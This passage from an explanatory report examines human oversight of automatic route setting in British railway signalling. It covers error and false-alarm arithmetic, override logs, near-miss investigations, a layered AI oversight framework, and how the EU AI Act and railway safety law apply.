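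The evidence on breaks is also general. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) warns that limits on hours alone can't manage fatigue, because they don't account for differences in workload, working conditions and personal circumstances. Two signallers may work the same eight hours, one on a quiet day with ARS and the other in constant disruption. A manager following this advice would relieve the second signaller sooner, but only if someone else can work that area.

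### One wrong route every two shifts

Suppose ARS sets 1,000 routes in a shift and gets one in 2,000 wrong. The number of wrong routes per shift is:

1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5

The signaller therefore meets one wrong route every two shifts, among about 2,000 right ones. Over a year of 220 shifts, the signaller would meet 110 wrong routes. A signaller who noticed 80 per cent of them would miss 22.

The 80 per cent is an assumption, and the real figure could be lower. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Balfe saw no loss of alertness in signal boxes, but did not count the errors that signallers missed.

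An independent check could help a great deal. If a second program missed only 10 per cent of wrong routes, and its misses had nothing to do with the signaller's, both would miss the same route about twice a year:

110 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 2

As on the Cambrian lines, the benefit depends on the check being independent of ARS. A program that used the same faulty timetable as ARS would approve the same wrong route.

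If the check only sounds an alarm, false alarms become a problem. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of wrong routes but also sounds for 1 per cent of right ones. In an average shift, it would sound about ten times for right routes and 0.45 times for wrong ones, so only one alarm in 23 would be genuine. Signallers would soon have good reason to ignore it. If it sounded for only 0.1 per cent of right routes, about three alarms in ten would be genuine.

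| Safeguard | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller watching | Can use information the software lacks, such as a phone call | Easily misses rare errors |
| Independent check that blocks a route | Acts before the error has any effect | Finds only the kinds of error its designers expected |
| Alarm | Draws attention to a problem while there is time to act | Loses its value if most alarms are false |
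| Log of overrides | Reveals faults that recur over many shifts | Omits errors that nobody noticed |
| Review of near misses | Can trace causes outside the control room | Begins only after something has gone wrong |

An analyst can detect a gradual change more easily from logs than a signaller can from experience. Suppose a new timetable doubles the error rate to one in 1,000 routes. One signaller would meet about ten wrong routes in ten shifts instead of five, and might attribute the increase to chance. An analyst with complete logs from 30 workstations would see about 30 errors in one round of shifts instead of the usual 15.

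Signallers often override ARS as a precaution, so the log should include a reason for each override, preferably one the signaller can choose with a click. RAIB found that much of the useful information in the industry's incident database was in free text, which is hard to search for trends.

Reviews of near misses are only useful if investigators look beyond the person who made the mistake. Of the 19 industry reports that RAIB examined, 15 classified the behaviour as a slip or lapse, and all 19 led to retraining, monitoring or development for the signaller. Only eight also recommended other changes, such as to equipment or staffing. Some managers who carried out preliminary investigations felt that possible disciplinary action overshadowed the investigations. RAIB recommended completely separating investigations from disciplinary action, which should also make signallers more willing to report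 their own mistakes.

### Oversight beyond the control room

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and give them training, information and the authority to act. They divide it into three layers: real-time oversight of individual decisions, systemic oversight of patterns across many decisions, and compliance oversight of whether the organisation follows the rules. One of their worked examples is air traffic control, where AI predicts traffic and flight paths, warns of possible collisions and suggests ways to avoid them.

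| Layer | Who does it | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Predictions, warnings and suggested flight paths | Accept, change or reject advice, or switch off a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, engineers and developers | Logs, error patterns and incident reports | Retrain or redesign the software, or change procedures |
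| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audits, safety reports and evidence of testing | Demand corrections or suspend a system |

If a controller rejects a suggested flight path that would bring two aircraft too close together, this prevents a problem in that case but leaves the software unchanged. If the system also logs the wind estimate behind each prediction, engineers may discover that controllers in several sectors are rejecting advice for the same reason. They can correct the wind data and test the new version in simulation, often for several weeks without an incident, before controllers use it. Compliance officers check that this testing took place.

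Older guidance, such as Bainbridge's paper and Balfe's principles, focuses on the operator and the design of the equipment. The framework adds a template for recording who is responsible at each layer and how problems pass between layers. Using it in the British signal boxes Balfe studied would have shown that there was no formal way to report timetable gaps to planners.

Gaube and colleagues credit a 1997 model of risk management for the idea of layered oversight. They tried their template on four examples, including hiring, medical diagnosis and air traffic. In the hiring example, they used it to identify a risk that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But they applied the template themselves and did not measure whether it reduced errors. The air traffic example is a general sketch rather than a study of a particular control centre.

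In the sketch, the AI relieves controllers of working out flight paths in their heads, yet they must use their own judgment to recognise an implausible prediction. The sketch does not resolve this difficulty. Elsewhere, Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They recommend investing in training but do not specify how much practice would be enough.

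### What does the AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, detect problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse its decisions and stop it safely, and the design should help them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. British ARS would meet some of these requirements better than others, because it is easy to stop but hard to understand.

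Article 14 does not apply directly to railway products, even high-risk ones. The Act groups railway equipment with other products that have their own safety legislation, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply to this group. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 106*, the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it adopts certain railway rules on AI safety components. This duty began on 27 July 2026. Railway companies will have to follow the oversight requirements once they appear in those rules.

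By contrast, Article 14 will apply directly to safety components in electricity supply, because the Act lists them among its high-risk uses.

The 2026 amendments kept the wording of Article 14 but changed when the high-risk rules apply and which systems they cover. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also narrow the term "safety component". AI used only to improve efficiency, performance or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

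Under this definition, the German dispatching assistant ADA-PMB is probably not a safety component, because its purpose is punctuality and the interlocking prevents a bad suggestion from causing a collision. Software that checked whether a train was too heavy for a line would be different, since the interlocking does not check this. The ARS rule at Motts Lane is harder to classify, because it was meant to save time but may have affected safety. British ARS may not count as AI, since it follows rules that engineers wrote.

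Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI even when the AI they use is not high-risk. The amendments weakened this duty, so employers must take measures such as training but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For a tool like ADA-PMB, this duty may be the Act's most direct effect on dispatchers.

### Railway safety law

For now, general railway safety law matters more to signallers than the AI Act does. The EU's Railway Safety Directive requires the companies that run the tracks to have a safety management system and an official safety authorisation. Britain's Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 impose similar requirements. Network Rail's *NR IM Safety Authorisation Part One* (2022) records revisions for a new European train-control system and for a company reorganisation, so the authorisation covers people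 and procedures as well as equipment.

Another EU regulation, which Britain kept when it left the EU, sets out how to assess the risks of a change to the railway. It covers operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones, so it can apply to a larger control area or to new software. The company proposing the change first decides whether it is significant for safety. When deciding, it must consider recent smaller changes together, which should help with a gradual increase in workload like the one at Dock Lane. If the change is significant, the company must identify the hazards, show that it has controlled the risks, and have an independent body assess its work.

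Regulators can act on workload without an AI-specific law. In March 2017, the Office of Rail and Road served Network Rail's Anglia route with an improvement notice, a legal order to correct a safety failing. The notice concerned how signallers made decisions at level crossings where the screen did not show a train's precise position, and how workload affected those decisions. After Network Rail assessed the risk and proposed improvements, the regulator issued a second notice requiring it to make them by 31 March 2021.
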